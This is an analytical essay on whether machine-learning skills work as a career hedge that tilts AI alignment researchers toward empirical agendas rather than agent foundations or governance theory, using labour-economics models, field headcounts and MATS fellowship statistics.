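# Transferable machine-learning skills as a career hedge, and their effect on the choice of alignment research agendas

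## Three kinds of alignment work and the changing balance between them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. The field is motivated by the fear that a capable enough misaligned system could form and carry out plans that strip humanity of its influence over the future. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses "alignment problem" only for the search for a technical way to prevent this. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers misuse and security, and most counts of the field cover AI safety as a whole rather than alignment alone.

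Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models, others prove theorems about idealised agents, and others write about how governments and companies should handle systems that nobody has built yet. The experiments teach programming and machine learning, which AI companies and many other employers pay for. By most accounts, the theoretical work teaches fewer skills that outside employers want. Some people therefore suspect that some researchers choose experiments partly as a career hedge, because the skills would keep their value if a career in alignment fell through. If enough researchers do this, the mix of alignment research depends on the job market as well as on researchers' views about what would make AI safe.

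### What the work consists of

Empirical alignment researchers train, test or examine actual machine-learning models. Their agendas, the lines of research they commit to for years, include interpretability, which studies a model's internals to find out why it produces its outputs; evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour; and control, which tries to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The daily work involves a lot of programming. Researchers think of a way to test a model, write the code, run it and examine the results.

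MATS, a large fellowship programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, publishes descriptions of how its research groups work. The biggest empirical group in its *Summer 2026* programme began with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out before starting work on an assigned project in week two. They then met their mentor weekly, and some teams also held short daily meetings among themselves. The usual result was a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A smaller group, on control, asked for solid Python skills and offered an hour a week to review the fellow's research log.

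The way MATS scores applicants gives an idea of which abilities count. According to its analysis of summer 2026 admissions, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, research skills made up 50% of the score for the empirical track, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Within the technical part, machine-learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%, or 7% of the total score.

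Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. One example is Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) divides theoretical alignment work into mathematical and conceptual work. Mathematical work ends in a theorem, a counterexample or a new framework. Conceptual work uses mathematics as one tool for telling whether a problem has been solved, and its arguments are rarely watertight. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group in Berkeley, told Rogers-Smith that he mostly thought up good properties for an algorithm to have, checked whether algorithms had them, and looked for algorithms that did.

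In summer 2026, Abram Demski led an agent foundations group at MATS on the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems. Each fellow had an hour alone with Demski and two hours in a group meeting every week, and spent the rest of the time mostly thinking and writing, with perhaps a little programming. MATS described a candidate's fit for the group as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A philosopher with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems are worth proving. This kind of work lacks regular experiments that could show an idea is wrong, and Rogers-Smith thinks these poor feedback loops make it easy to get lost in theory that doesn't help with alignment.

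Alignment theory includes more than agent foundations. ARC, for example, looks for a mathematical explanation of how neural networks come to behave as they do. It wants fellows with a strong mathematics background, so it draws on much the same people as Demski does, but its subject is much closer to present-day AI. Statistics on "theory" usually include both kinds of work.

Governance theory is conceptual research on how advanced AI should be governed, including who should control it, what rules should bind its makers, and what states might agree on. Its output is mainly written argument. It differs from practical policy work, such as drafting legislation or advising an agency. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme, which ended on 4 December 2026, made roughly the same distinction between its Strategy and Forecasting track and its Policy and Governance track. One group of mentors offered projects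 that build on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of how AI development might go. Fellows could write further scenarios or work out how to influence the decisions that determine how the scenario unfolds. They met their mentors weekly and discussed drafts and tasks online between meetings.

### How a career runs

A typical career starts with a fellowship. The MATS programme lasts ten to twelve weeks and gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and MATS made 126 offers (5.7%). Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Others live on short grants as independent researchers. The next step is a longer-term job at a nonprofit, a university or a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, such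 as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The figure doesn't show where the other 25% went or whether they left by choice.

The guides distinguish two roles within the field. Research leads propose projects and set the direction. Research contributors carry out projects others propose, and are valued for doing so quickly and well. Most leads hold a PhD, but contributors in empirical work often don't need one. For example, Google DeepMind's rough test for a research engineer was whether the candidate could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

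Theorists have very few contributor roles open to them. As of May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of such posts at only one organisation, ARC. 80,000 Hours later listed a few more at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and guessed that most of the rest were in universities, for example as PhD places. A good programmer with no ideas of their own about alignment can take a salaried job in empirical research and learn the rest there. Outside a PhD or one of the few contributor posts, a good mathematician in the same position has to act as a research lead almost from the start, often on a grant. This difference alone would push newcomers toward empirical work, even if none of them considered what they would do if alignment didn't work out.

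### The claim in four premises

Rogers-Smith's guide contains one of the plainest statements of the idea behind the hedge. Rogers-Smith calls theoretical work "much riskier" than work focused on machine learning because it builds fewer transferable skills (skills that employers outside a researcher's present field also pay for), earns less credibility outside the alignment community, and has hardly any institutions to support it. Only the point about skills concerns the hedge itself, and Rogers-Smith acknowledges not knowing much about theoretical work. 80,000 Hours tells readers that technical safety is hard to enter but that those who get in are well paid and have "lots of backup options". The remark is about technical safety research as a whole, not experiments in particular.

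Neither guide says that researchers in fact choose their agendas on this basis, still less that such choices have reshaped the field. To get there from the warning takes four premises:

1. Empirical work builds more marketable skills than agent foundations or governance theory does.
2. Careers in alignment are insecure enough for that difference to matter.
3. Researchers weigh the difference when they choose an agenda.
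4. The effect of their doing so is large beside the other causes of the shift toward empirical work, among them sincere belief about which research matters, funding, the jobs on offer and the skills people arrive with.

All four have to hold for the full claim to be true, and each needs different evidence. Wages and job advertisements can help show whether the skills are marketable, but not why researchers choose their work. Even if all researchers gave some weight to their fallback options, nearly all of them might still do the work they would have done anyway. The balance of the field can also change without any researcher switching agendas, if most newcomers are machine-learning engineers.

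### How far the balance has moved

The most detailed headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists every AI safety organisation he could find and estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for 2025, compared with about 300 and 100 for 2022. These estimates are rough, because he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications and then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

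McAleese gives each technical organisation a single category. In the latest version of his table, the organisations active in 2025 add up as follows.

| Category | FTEs, 2025 | Share of technical total |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 5% |
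| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical AI safety research (ARC) | 4 | 1% |
| Six smaller categories | 16 | 3% |
| Total | 604 | 100% |

The four largest categories are mainly empirical and account for 494 of the 604 FTEs, or 82%. Agent foundations has eight people at three small organisations, and adding ARC brings the number of theorists to twelve, about 2% of the total. That is certainly too low, because the table puts each organisation in a single category and so doesn't separately count theorists at mostly empirical organisations. For example, Google DeepMind has a group on causal incentives that 80,000 Hours counts as theoretical, but all 30 of the company's FTEs are in the miscellaneous row. Still, even if there were several times as many theorists as the table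 suggests, they would be a small minority.

The total count is probably also too low. One reader of McAleese's post put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that he keeps revising his figures for past years upward, and estimated from this that the present figure might need to rise by 50 to 100%. No comparable count for 2026 seems to have appeared. In March, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be the same order of magnitude as McAleese's count.

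Showing that agent foundations' share has declined requires figures for earlier years. McAleese's model gives crude estimates of these by assuming that every organisation has had its present size since the year it was founded. On that assumption, agent foundations had 12 of 110 technical FTEs in 2017 (11%), 18 of 522 in 2023 (3.4%) and 8 of 604 in 2025 (1.3%).

Agent foundations grew by half between 2017 and 2023, but its share fell by more than two thirds because the rest of the field grew much faster. Its share could have fallen this way without anyone leaving theory. Agent foundations itself shrank only after 2023.

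The early share was probably higher than 11%, since assuming constant size means counting 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, compared with about 50 in the model. Ten theorists would be a third of a field of 30. This makes the 11% starting figure unreliable but doesn't change the direction of the trend.

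The drop after 2023 has a single cause, the departure of the Agent Foundations team from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000 and was long the home of agent foundations. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team would leave at the end of that month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI capabilities were advancing. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. McAleese's table lists MIRI's agent foundations work with ten FTEs and marks it as closed in 2024. His non-technical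 table also lists MIRI, with five FTEs in advocacy.

Ten of the eighteen agent foundations FTEs therefore disappeared from the count because of one employer's decision. The stated motive was a belief about timing, and the people who held it were not choosing their own careers, so the largest single fall in the number of theorists is no evidence of hedging. It may also overstate the loss of research, because a table of organisations largely omits people who continue their work alone. The closure does support the premise about insecurity. Demski (2024), who was on the team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Much of his research time that year had gone first into the decision process at MIRI and then into grant and job applications.

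Non-technical work grew faster than technical work, partly because governments opened their own AI offices, but estimates of the difference vary widely. McAleese's totals show non-technical work growing fivefold in three years while technical work doubled, which would raise the non-technical share of the field from a quarter to 45%. The real gap is probably narrower, because he says he included more organisations the second time. Those that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in his 2025 table, nearly three times the total he estimated for 2022. That increase reflects both growth inside the organisations and the longer list. Counting the organisations that existed in 2022 at their 2025 size, as for agent foundations, gives growth since 2022 of 66% for non-technical work and 56% for technical work. The curves he fitted to the whole period since 2010 show growth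 of about 30% and 21% a year, respectively.

The table doesn't separate governance theory from practical governance work. It assigns 223 FTEs to governance, 161 to research and 79 to advocacy, and the governance figure includes 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK's AI Security Institute, where much of the work must be practical. Governance theory may well have grown in absolute terms, though the table doesn't show whether its share of the field rose or fell. The growth in governance counts against the crudest form of the hedge claim, that people simply crowd into machine learning. But practical policy work also has employers outside the field, so a cautious person could choose it as a hedge too.

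### Who applies, and for what

Fellowships show the balance among people entering the field. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS sorted mentors into five tracks, and agent foundations shared one of them, "agency", with cooperative AI, value learning and shard theory.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
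| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

Sixteen per cent of mentors is a long way above the 1% in McAleese's table. The wider label explains part of the difference. MATS's own policy may explain some more, since it accepted a number of mentors with middling ratings in order to keep its research varied. Only one of the twelve advisers who rated the mentors worked on agent foundations. Would-be mentors in agency did not fare worst, however: MATS took 40% of them, against 29% of those in interpretability. (The programme's name has changed in the meantime. MATS used to stand for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. It would be unwise to read much into that.)

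The summer 2026 figures cover the applicants themselves.

| Track | Applied | Share of 2,203 applicants | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 76% | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 17% | 20 |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because applicants could pick several tracks, and picked about 1.6 on average. For the same reason, the table can't be compared with the 2024 mentor shares or used to show a trend. It does show that theory still attracts people. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* puts the entire pool at 1,184 four cohorts earlier, and the 687 applicants who ticked theory in 2026 are more than half that number. Theory does not look like a dying subject, though many of the 687 may have had ARC's kind of theory in mind rather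 than agent foundations.

Many of the 687 applicants interested in theory had also ticked the empirical box. Only 520 of all 2,203 applicants left that box empty, so at least 167 of the 687 must have ticked both. The minimum overlap is proportionally larger among those with offers. Only 19 of the 126 had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 successful applicants interested in theory were also open to experiments, and some of the 36 will have received their offer from an empirical mentor. An applicant gives up almost nothing by ticking a second box, and doing so could express wide curiosity as easily as caution about the future. Hedging would become visible later, when the same person has to choose one line of work and give up the other.

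## What makes a skill a career hedge

A researcher who switches from proofs to experiments also develops different skills. If their alignment career ends, how much that difference matters depends on who else wants those skills. Labour economists have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly for ordinary firms, and their theories apply fairly well to alignment.

### From general skills to skill weights

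Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general from specific training. General training is useful to many employers. A machinist trained in the army, for example, can use those skills at a steel or aircraft firm. Specific training raises productivity more at the employer that provides it than anywhere else. Fighter pilots learn a lot that civilian firms hardly need.

In Becker's model, workers with general training lose little when laid off because they earn what other firms would pay them, whereas workers with specific training lose the premium they earned over other firms' offers. A competitive firm has no reason to pay for skills that a rival could hire away, so trainees pay for general training by accepting low wages while they learn. Firm and worker share the cost of specific training. Loewenstein and Spletzer found in survey data, however, that employers often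 pay for training that looks general.

Alignment skills don't fit neatly into Becker's division between general and firm-specific skills. Little of what an agent foundations researcher learns is useful to only one organisation, since mathematicians also prove theorems and philosophers also analyse concepts. These skills are therefore general by Becker's definition, yet people in the field describe them as hard to sell to employers.

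In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) argues that all skills are general but that firms weight them differently. Lazear's example is a small Silicon Valley start-up that sells tax software, whose managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but few if any others want all three in the same proportions. A manager who leaves will probably end up at a firm that has no use for some of their knowledge.

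Lazear's model has two skills, *A* and *B*. A firm that gives weight λ to skill *A* pays

*y* = λ*A* + (1 − λ)*B*.

Workers choose how much of each skill to learn before they know whether they will keep their job. They keep learning skill *A* until the cost of learning a little more equals the expected reward, *p*λ₁ + (1 − *p*)λ̄, where *p* is the chance of staying, λ₁ is the weight on *A* at the present firm, and λ̄ is the average weight elsewhere.

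For example, suppose the present firm rewards only *A*, while half of the other firms reward only *A* and half only *B*. Suppose learning costs are half the square of the skill level, so that workers acquire each skill exactly up to its expected reward. A worker with a 90% chance of staying learns 0.95 of *A* and 0.05 of *B*. A second worker, with a 30% chance of staying, learns 0.65 of *A* and 0.35 of *B*. If both stay, the first earns 0.95 and the second 0.65. If both have to move to a firm that rewards only *B*, the first earns 0.05 and the second 0.35. Workers like the second "hedge", in Lazear's word, by giving up some pay in the present job for better protection against the worst outcome.

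The table below applies the idea to alignment. The weights are invented, and serve only to show how the reasoning goes.

| Employer | Training code | Experiment design | Proof | Conceptual analysis | Policy writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical alignment team | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Agent foundations group | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Governance theory group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
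| Capabilities team at a frontier lab | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Other company using machine learning | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Mathematics department | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Government agency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 60% |

Three hypothetical researchers each score 9 out of 10 on two skills and 2 on the other three. The experimenter is good at training code and experiment design, the theorist at proof and conceptual analysis, and the governance theorist at conceptual analysis and policy writing. When each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added, the experimenter gets 7.6 at the empirical alignment team and 8.3 at both outside machine-learning employers. The theorist gets 9 at the agent foundations group and the mathematics department, but 2.7 at the machine-learning employers. The governance theorist gets 9 at their own group and 8.3 at the government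 agency.

On these weights, the theorist has an outside employer who fits perfectly, but such an employer rarely has a vacancy. Lazear calls a labour market thick when offers are common and employers want similar mixes of skills. He models a thicker market as one where a worker who loses a job gets two offers and takes the better. Suppose eight in ten outside openings are in machine learning, one is in a mathematics department and one is in government. With one random offer, the experimenter can expect a score of 7.1 and the theorist 3.5, and with two offers, 8.1 and 4.1. Even after ten offers, there is about a one-in-three chance that the theorist has not been offered the mathematics job.

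These scores measure fit, not pay, and a software company may well pay a middling match more than a university pays a perfect one. The governance theorist's 8.3 also depends on the generous assumption that writing about how states might one day govern advanced AI teaches the kind of writing an agency needs now. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* credits established policy routes, such as fellowships and government posts, with building transferable professional skills, but those routes involve practical policy work, and theoretical work may not build the same skills.

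Some evidence supports comparing jobs by their content in this way. *How general is human capital?*, a study of tasks in different occupations, found that workers who change occupation tend to move to one with similar tasks. It also found that skills are more portable than economists had thought, which is a reason not to assume that a theorist's skills are worthless elsewhere.

### When a choice counts as hedging

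A career hedge is a choice of work made partly because its skills will keep their value if the researcher's alignment career fails. Failure could mean that a grant runs out, an employer closes a team (as MIRI did), or the research goes nowhere. The researcher then falls back on an outside option, the best job available outside alignment research. Someone who hedges may also believe in the work, but the fallback must have influenced their choice. A person who learns to train models purely out of curiosity gains a marketable skill but has not hedged.

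Effective altruists have long had a similar idea. According to *Career capital*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, 80,000 Hours used to recommend "flexible career capital" to people unsure of their careers, meaning skills, connections and credentials that are useful in many jobs. It later emphasized this less. The aim was to do more good over a lifetime, not to protect an income. But someone who wants a fallback in another charitable cause is still hedging, because they are preparing for the possibility that their present career goes wrong.

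A researcher has no reason to hedge if their alignment career can't fail, or if outside employers value the skills of every agenda equally. These two conditions help distinguish hedging from several other reasons for choosing experiments.

The simplest reason other than hedging to choose empirical alignment work is that the jobs may pay better than theoretical ones or be easier to get. A researcher with a guaranteed job for life would still have reason to prefer the better salary, even if high wages at AI companies had raised it, because the preference doesn't depend on the prospect of leaving alignment research.

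Marketable skills can also help a researcher get a raise from their present employer, who knows that other firms would hire them. The researcher gains by staying, so this isn't a hedge either. Economists have found the effect hard to measure because whatever makes a worker attractive to other firms usually makes them more productive in their present job too. Caldwell and Harmon, in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, tried to solve this problem by using monthly Danish wage records to isolate changes in what workers learn about other jobs through former coworkers. Barrela (2026), in *The Value of Outside Options*, found that a 10% rise in the quality of other firms in a worker's market went with 3% higher real wages on average, but the relationship turned negative after controlling for shocks common to the whole market. Better outside options therefore may not always raise pay in the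 present job.

Career concerns are easy to mistake for hedging. These are worries about how current performance will affect employers' view of one's ability, and so one's future pay. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models a labor market in which nobody knows at first how talented a manager is, and employers infer it from results. In the model, managers work hardest early on, when each result changes employers' opinions most. Risk-averse managers may also avoid projects that would clearly show how able they are.

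Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that worries about reputation can make managers copy one another and ignore what they know themselves. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, without knowing which, and gets a private signal about the investment. Only smart managers' signals carry information. Suppose half of all managers are smart, a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time and a dumb one's 50%, and the investment has a 60% chance of paying off. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, but the second gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the second manager again puts the chance of success at 60%. If employers assume that each manager followed their own signal, they will put the chance that a manager is smart at 62% after a correct decision and 29% after a wrong one. On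 average, they will then rate the second manager 48% likely to be smart if he invests and 42% if he declines, which gives him a reason to copy the first manager.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required smart managers to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is necessary only in a special case, which in the example above is a prior chance of success of exactly 50%. They also distinguished reputational herding from statistical herding, where people copy others because earlier choices are evidence about what works. A newcomer to alignment might join an interpretability team because many able people chose interpretability, or because failing alongside them looks better than failing alone at agent foundations. Neither reason involves transferable skills. If every employer could see exactly how able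 the newcomer was, the reputational worry would vanish, but a software company would still have more use for someone who can write training code than for someone who can prove theorems about idealised agents.

The two motives are hard to tell apart in data. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) point out in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* that career concerns are stronger the further a worker is from retirement. But a young researcher also has the most years left to use a marketable skill. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which uses stock analysts to test a model of herding, predicts that people with high reputations herd less. But well-known alignment researchers are presumably also the least afraid of being out of work. If young and unknown researchers favoured experiments, either motive could explain it.

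Experiments also give results that are easier to measure. Some people enjoy finding out within days whether an idea worked. Others may want results that a hiring committee can count. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 22 publications in 2013, compared with 12.5 in 2005. If alignment funders judge people similarly, publishing steadily makes an alignment career less likely to fail. A hedge reduces the harm if that career does fail. Experimental work may do both, but only its value as a hedge depends on what outside employers want.

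### Some hard cases

A machine-learning engineer who joins the field already has a fallback. An empirical agenda adds to this person's security mainly by keeping their skills up to date, and a year or two of agent foundations would reduce that security less than it would for a recent mathematics graduate. Strong outside options are therefore not evidence of hedging, and may even free someone to take up theory. If most such engineers choose experiments anyway, the more likely reason is that they're good at them. Lazear also describes this kind of matching, in which workers do best at firms that put the most weight on skills they already have.

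Some alignment researchers would refuse capabilities work (work whose main aim is to make AI systems more able) on principle. A job that someone would never take is no use as a fallback, however well it pays. Caldwell and Danieli's measure in *Outside Options in the Labor Market* therefore includes workers' preferences and commuting costs as well as their skills. In the table above, an experimenter who rules out the capabilities team still scores 8.3 at the other company using machine learning. If they object to all commercial machine learning, their best remaining score is 2.7, at the government agency, and the theorist who could move to a mathematics department has the better outside option.

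Savings and tenure both reduce the need for a hedge. Savings make a gap in funding easier to get through, and the wiki entry on career capital counts them, as "runway", alongside skills. Tenure makes a gap unlikely, so a tenured mathematician can spend five years on agent foundations and still have a salary if nothing comes of it. An independent researcher doesn't have that security, even on a decent income. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* is by a self-employed researcher on the theory of agency who expected to make about $90,000 that year from grants. Income like that can build up savings, but keeping it depends on winning more grants. If hedging matters much, people with tenure or savings should be more willing to do theory than others with the same skills and beliefs.

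The idea of a hedge fits least well when the fallback pays more than the alignment job. Insurance is meant to cover a loss, and a researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a much better-paid job in industry doesn't seem to have suffered one. In Lazear's model, workers who think they are very unlikely to stay learn mostly what other firms want, and losing the job is then "good luck rather than bad".

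Machine-learning skills that lead to a better-paid industry job are a hedge only if the researcher would turn that job down today. A researcher who would turn it down because alignment matters more to them than money loses something when their alignment career ends, and the higher salary partly compensates for that loss. If they would accept the job at once, they are using alignment research to get into industry, which they prefer. Both kinds of researcher have reason to choose experiments, and their CVs may look identical, but the second would leave even if alignment funding were secure.

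To work as a hedge, a skill must also be in demand when the alignment career fails. If one person's grant runs out, the market for machine-learning engineers is unaffected. But if investment in AI collapsed, donors' money and industry jobs might disappear together, and the skills would offer little protection just when many people needed it. Many alignment careers can fail at once. A comment on the forum post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, written during an earlier shortage, said that most people's funding came directly or indirectly from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. If a funder of that size cut back, theorists would compete with one another for the same few university posts, while experimenters would enter a far larger market.

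### Choice and survival

Outside options can change the make-up of a field through choice or survival. Through choice, researchers take their fallback into account and choose experimental work more often than they otherwise would. They don't have to do this deliberately, and the fallback may work partly by making some research seem more important. Through survival, researchers choose their agendas without considering fallbacks, but some run out of funding, and those with marketable skills more often find a way to stay in the field.

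The theory behind the survival route goes back to Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Eventually only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight they never had. Smaldino and McElreath apply similar reasoning to science. Although every researcher in their model is honest, methods that lead to more publications still spread, because the labs that use them place more students and attract more imitators. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* notes that this kind of selection requires only that hiring and promotion have bottlenecks and that the trait in question is linked to getting through them.

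Funding is a bottleneck in alignment. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher that was funded for nine months of 2019 and early 2020 and eventually abandoned. The post calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. An experimenter who ran out of funding might do contract programming for half a year and then apply again. But losing a job doesn't always drive theorists out. Abram Demski was still working on agent foundations two years after he lost his job at MIRI.

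A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a field starts with 100 experimenters and 100 theorists, and a fifth of each group loses funding every year. If 80% of the experimenters who lose funding return but only 40% of the theorists do, 82 experimenters and 53 theorists remain after five years. The experimenters' share rises from 50% to 61%, even though nobody chose their work as a hedge.

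But marketable skills also make it easier to leave. Becker noticed this in the American military, which paid for training and then offered skilled people less than civilian employers did. Recruits for skilled jobs were easy to find, but the more useful their training was in civilian life, the less likely they were to re-enlist. More than 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. MATS is in a similar position, since it pays its fellows while they learn skills that AI companies want. In the example above, if companies also hired away 10% of the remaining experimenters each year, 48 would be left after five years, fewer than the 53 theorists. The survival route favours experiments only while marketable skills bring back more people than they draw away. In this example, the two effects cancel out when companies hire away about 8% of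 the remaining experimenters a year.

The two routes need different evidence. The choice route requires researchers to weigh their fallbacks, and its effect should be visible when they enter the field or switch agendas. The survival route works even if nobody weighs fallbacks, and would be visible in who leaves and who returns. It can also affect who enters later, because researchers who stay become mentors. If more experimenters stay, more newcomers will learn to do experiments, and an outsider looking only at the newcomers could easily conclude that they chose experimental work as a career hedge.

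## A worked model of choosing an agenda

This section uses a small model with rough numbers to illustrate the choice route, in which researchers consider their fallback when they pick an agenda. The model is only illustrative because nobody has measured most of its inputs for alignment researchers, and its salaries are round figures rather than documented ones.

### One person's choice

A researcher chooses once between an empirical agenda and theory, here meaning agent foundations. The value of each agenda to them is

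*V* = *m* + *p* · *u*(*w*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*o*).

Here *m* is how much the researcher values the work for its importance, *p* is the chance that they get a lasting alignment post, and *w* is the yearly pay in that post. If they don't get one, they earn *o*, their outside option. The function *u* turns income into utility. The researcher picks the agenda with the higher *V*.

Suppose *u* is the natural logarithm. Then doubling income is worth the same to someone earning $50,000 as to someone earning $100,000, and both are moderately averse to risk. On the scale economists use, indifference to risk scores 0 and log utility scores 1. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, it puts the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, so log utility is a reasonable starting point but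 may understate people's aversion to risk.

Let *p* be 0.4 for both agendas, and let *w* be the same for both, which keeps out the separate attraction of better-paid alignment jobs. The outside option is $250,000 after empirical work and $90,000 after theory. Alignment pay then cancels, and apart from *m* the empirical agenda leads by

0.6 × ln(250/90) ≈ 0.61.

A researcher will choose theory only if they value it above experiments by more than 0.61. The scale is logarithmic and *e* to the power 0.61 is about 1.85, so the preference for theory must be worth more to them than an 85% rise in income that they would receive whether or not the alignment career lasts. If only the alignment salary rose, it would have to be 4.6 times as high to be worth as much, because the researcher has just a 40% chance of earning it.

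Scientists give up pay for work they like, though usually less than this. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received from different employers. Firms that let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. A biologist just willing to accept that reduction would value publishing at 0.29 on the model's scale. A researcher would have to value theory at about twice that.

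Much of the 0.61 comes from the experimenter's higher fallback pay and has little to do with insurance. If alignment posts pay $100,000, the experimenter earns $100,000 if alignment works out and $250,000 if it doesn't. The theorist earns $100,000 or $90,000, which is a steadier income. The experimenter's fallback can still be a career hedge if they would turn down the $250,000 job today, but they would want the higher pay even if they didn't mind risk.

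To isolate the value of insurance, give both agendas a fallback that averages $120,000. After one agenda the researcher is certain to get $120,000. After the other they have an even chance of $200,000 or $40,000. The gap is now

0.6 × [ln 120 − ½(ln 200 + ln 40)] ≈ 0.18,

worth as much as a 19% rise in income. This figure depends heavily on how cautious the person is. With a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, and alignment pay of $150,000, the safe fallback is worth a 52% rise. The original comparison hardly changes: 84% instead of 85%.

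### From one person to a field

Researchers disagree about which work matters. A person's relative conviction is their *m* for theory minus their *m* for empirical work. Suppose it is normally distributed across the field with a mean of 0. Half the field would then choose theory if the fallbacks were equal. If there is a gap between the fallbacks, only people whose relative conviction exceeds it choose theory, and their number depends on how widely convictions vary.

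| Standard deviation of relative conviction | Theory's share, equal fallbacks | Theory's share, gap of 0.61 | Theory's share, insurance only (0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 2% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 43% |
| 3 | 50% | 42% | 48% |

The hedge changes the choice only of people who prefer theory by less than the gap. That includes nearly everyone who prefers theory if people's convictions are all fairly mild, but few of them if convictions are strong.

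The closest published model, in *Identifying idiosyncratic career taste and skill with income risk* (Barth, Shore and Jensen, 2017), gives some idea of a realistic spread. It defines the value of a career as the logarithm of its typical pay, minus a penalty for income risk, plus a term for how well the career fits the person. If only pay and risk mattered, the most risk-tolerant people would hold all the riskiest jobs. Among 1,490 American men, the more risk-tolerant tended to have more volatile incomes, but the link was weak. Barth and colleagues infer that fit matters a lot, since it so often outweighs risk.

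Barth and colleagues' main estimate of the spread of fit is 0.649, with a 90% interval from 0.279 to 2.749. For a choice between two careers, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the table's terms. Using their distribution in the alignment example leaves theory with 28% of researchers, with a range of 10% to 44% across the interval. When they allowed for errors in measuring income volatility, the estimate rose to about 3.1, which would leave theory with 45%, but the interval became too wide to be useful.

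Fit in their model includes skill as well as taste, though they attribute at least half of it to taste. The bigger difficulty is that the men they studied were choosing among all careers. Two agendas within alignment may differ less than teaching and sales do, which would give the hedge more effect on the choice. But people who think only one of the agendas could prevent a catastrophe may feel far more strongly about their choice than most people do about their jobs.

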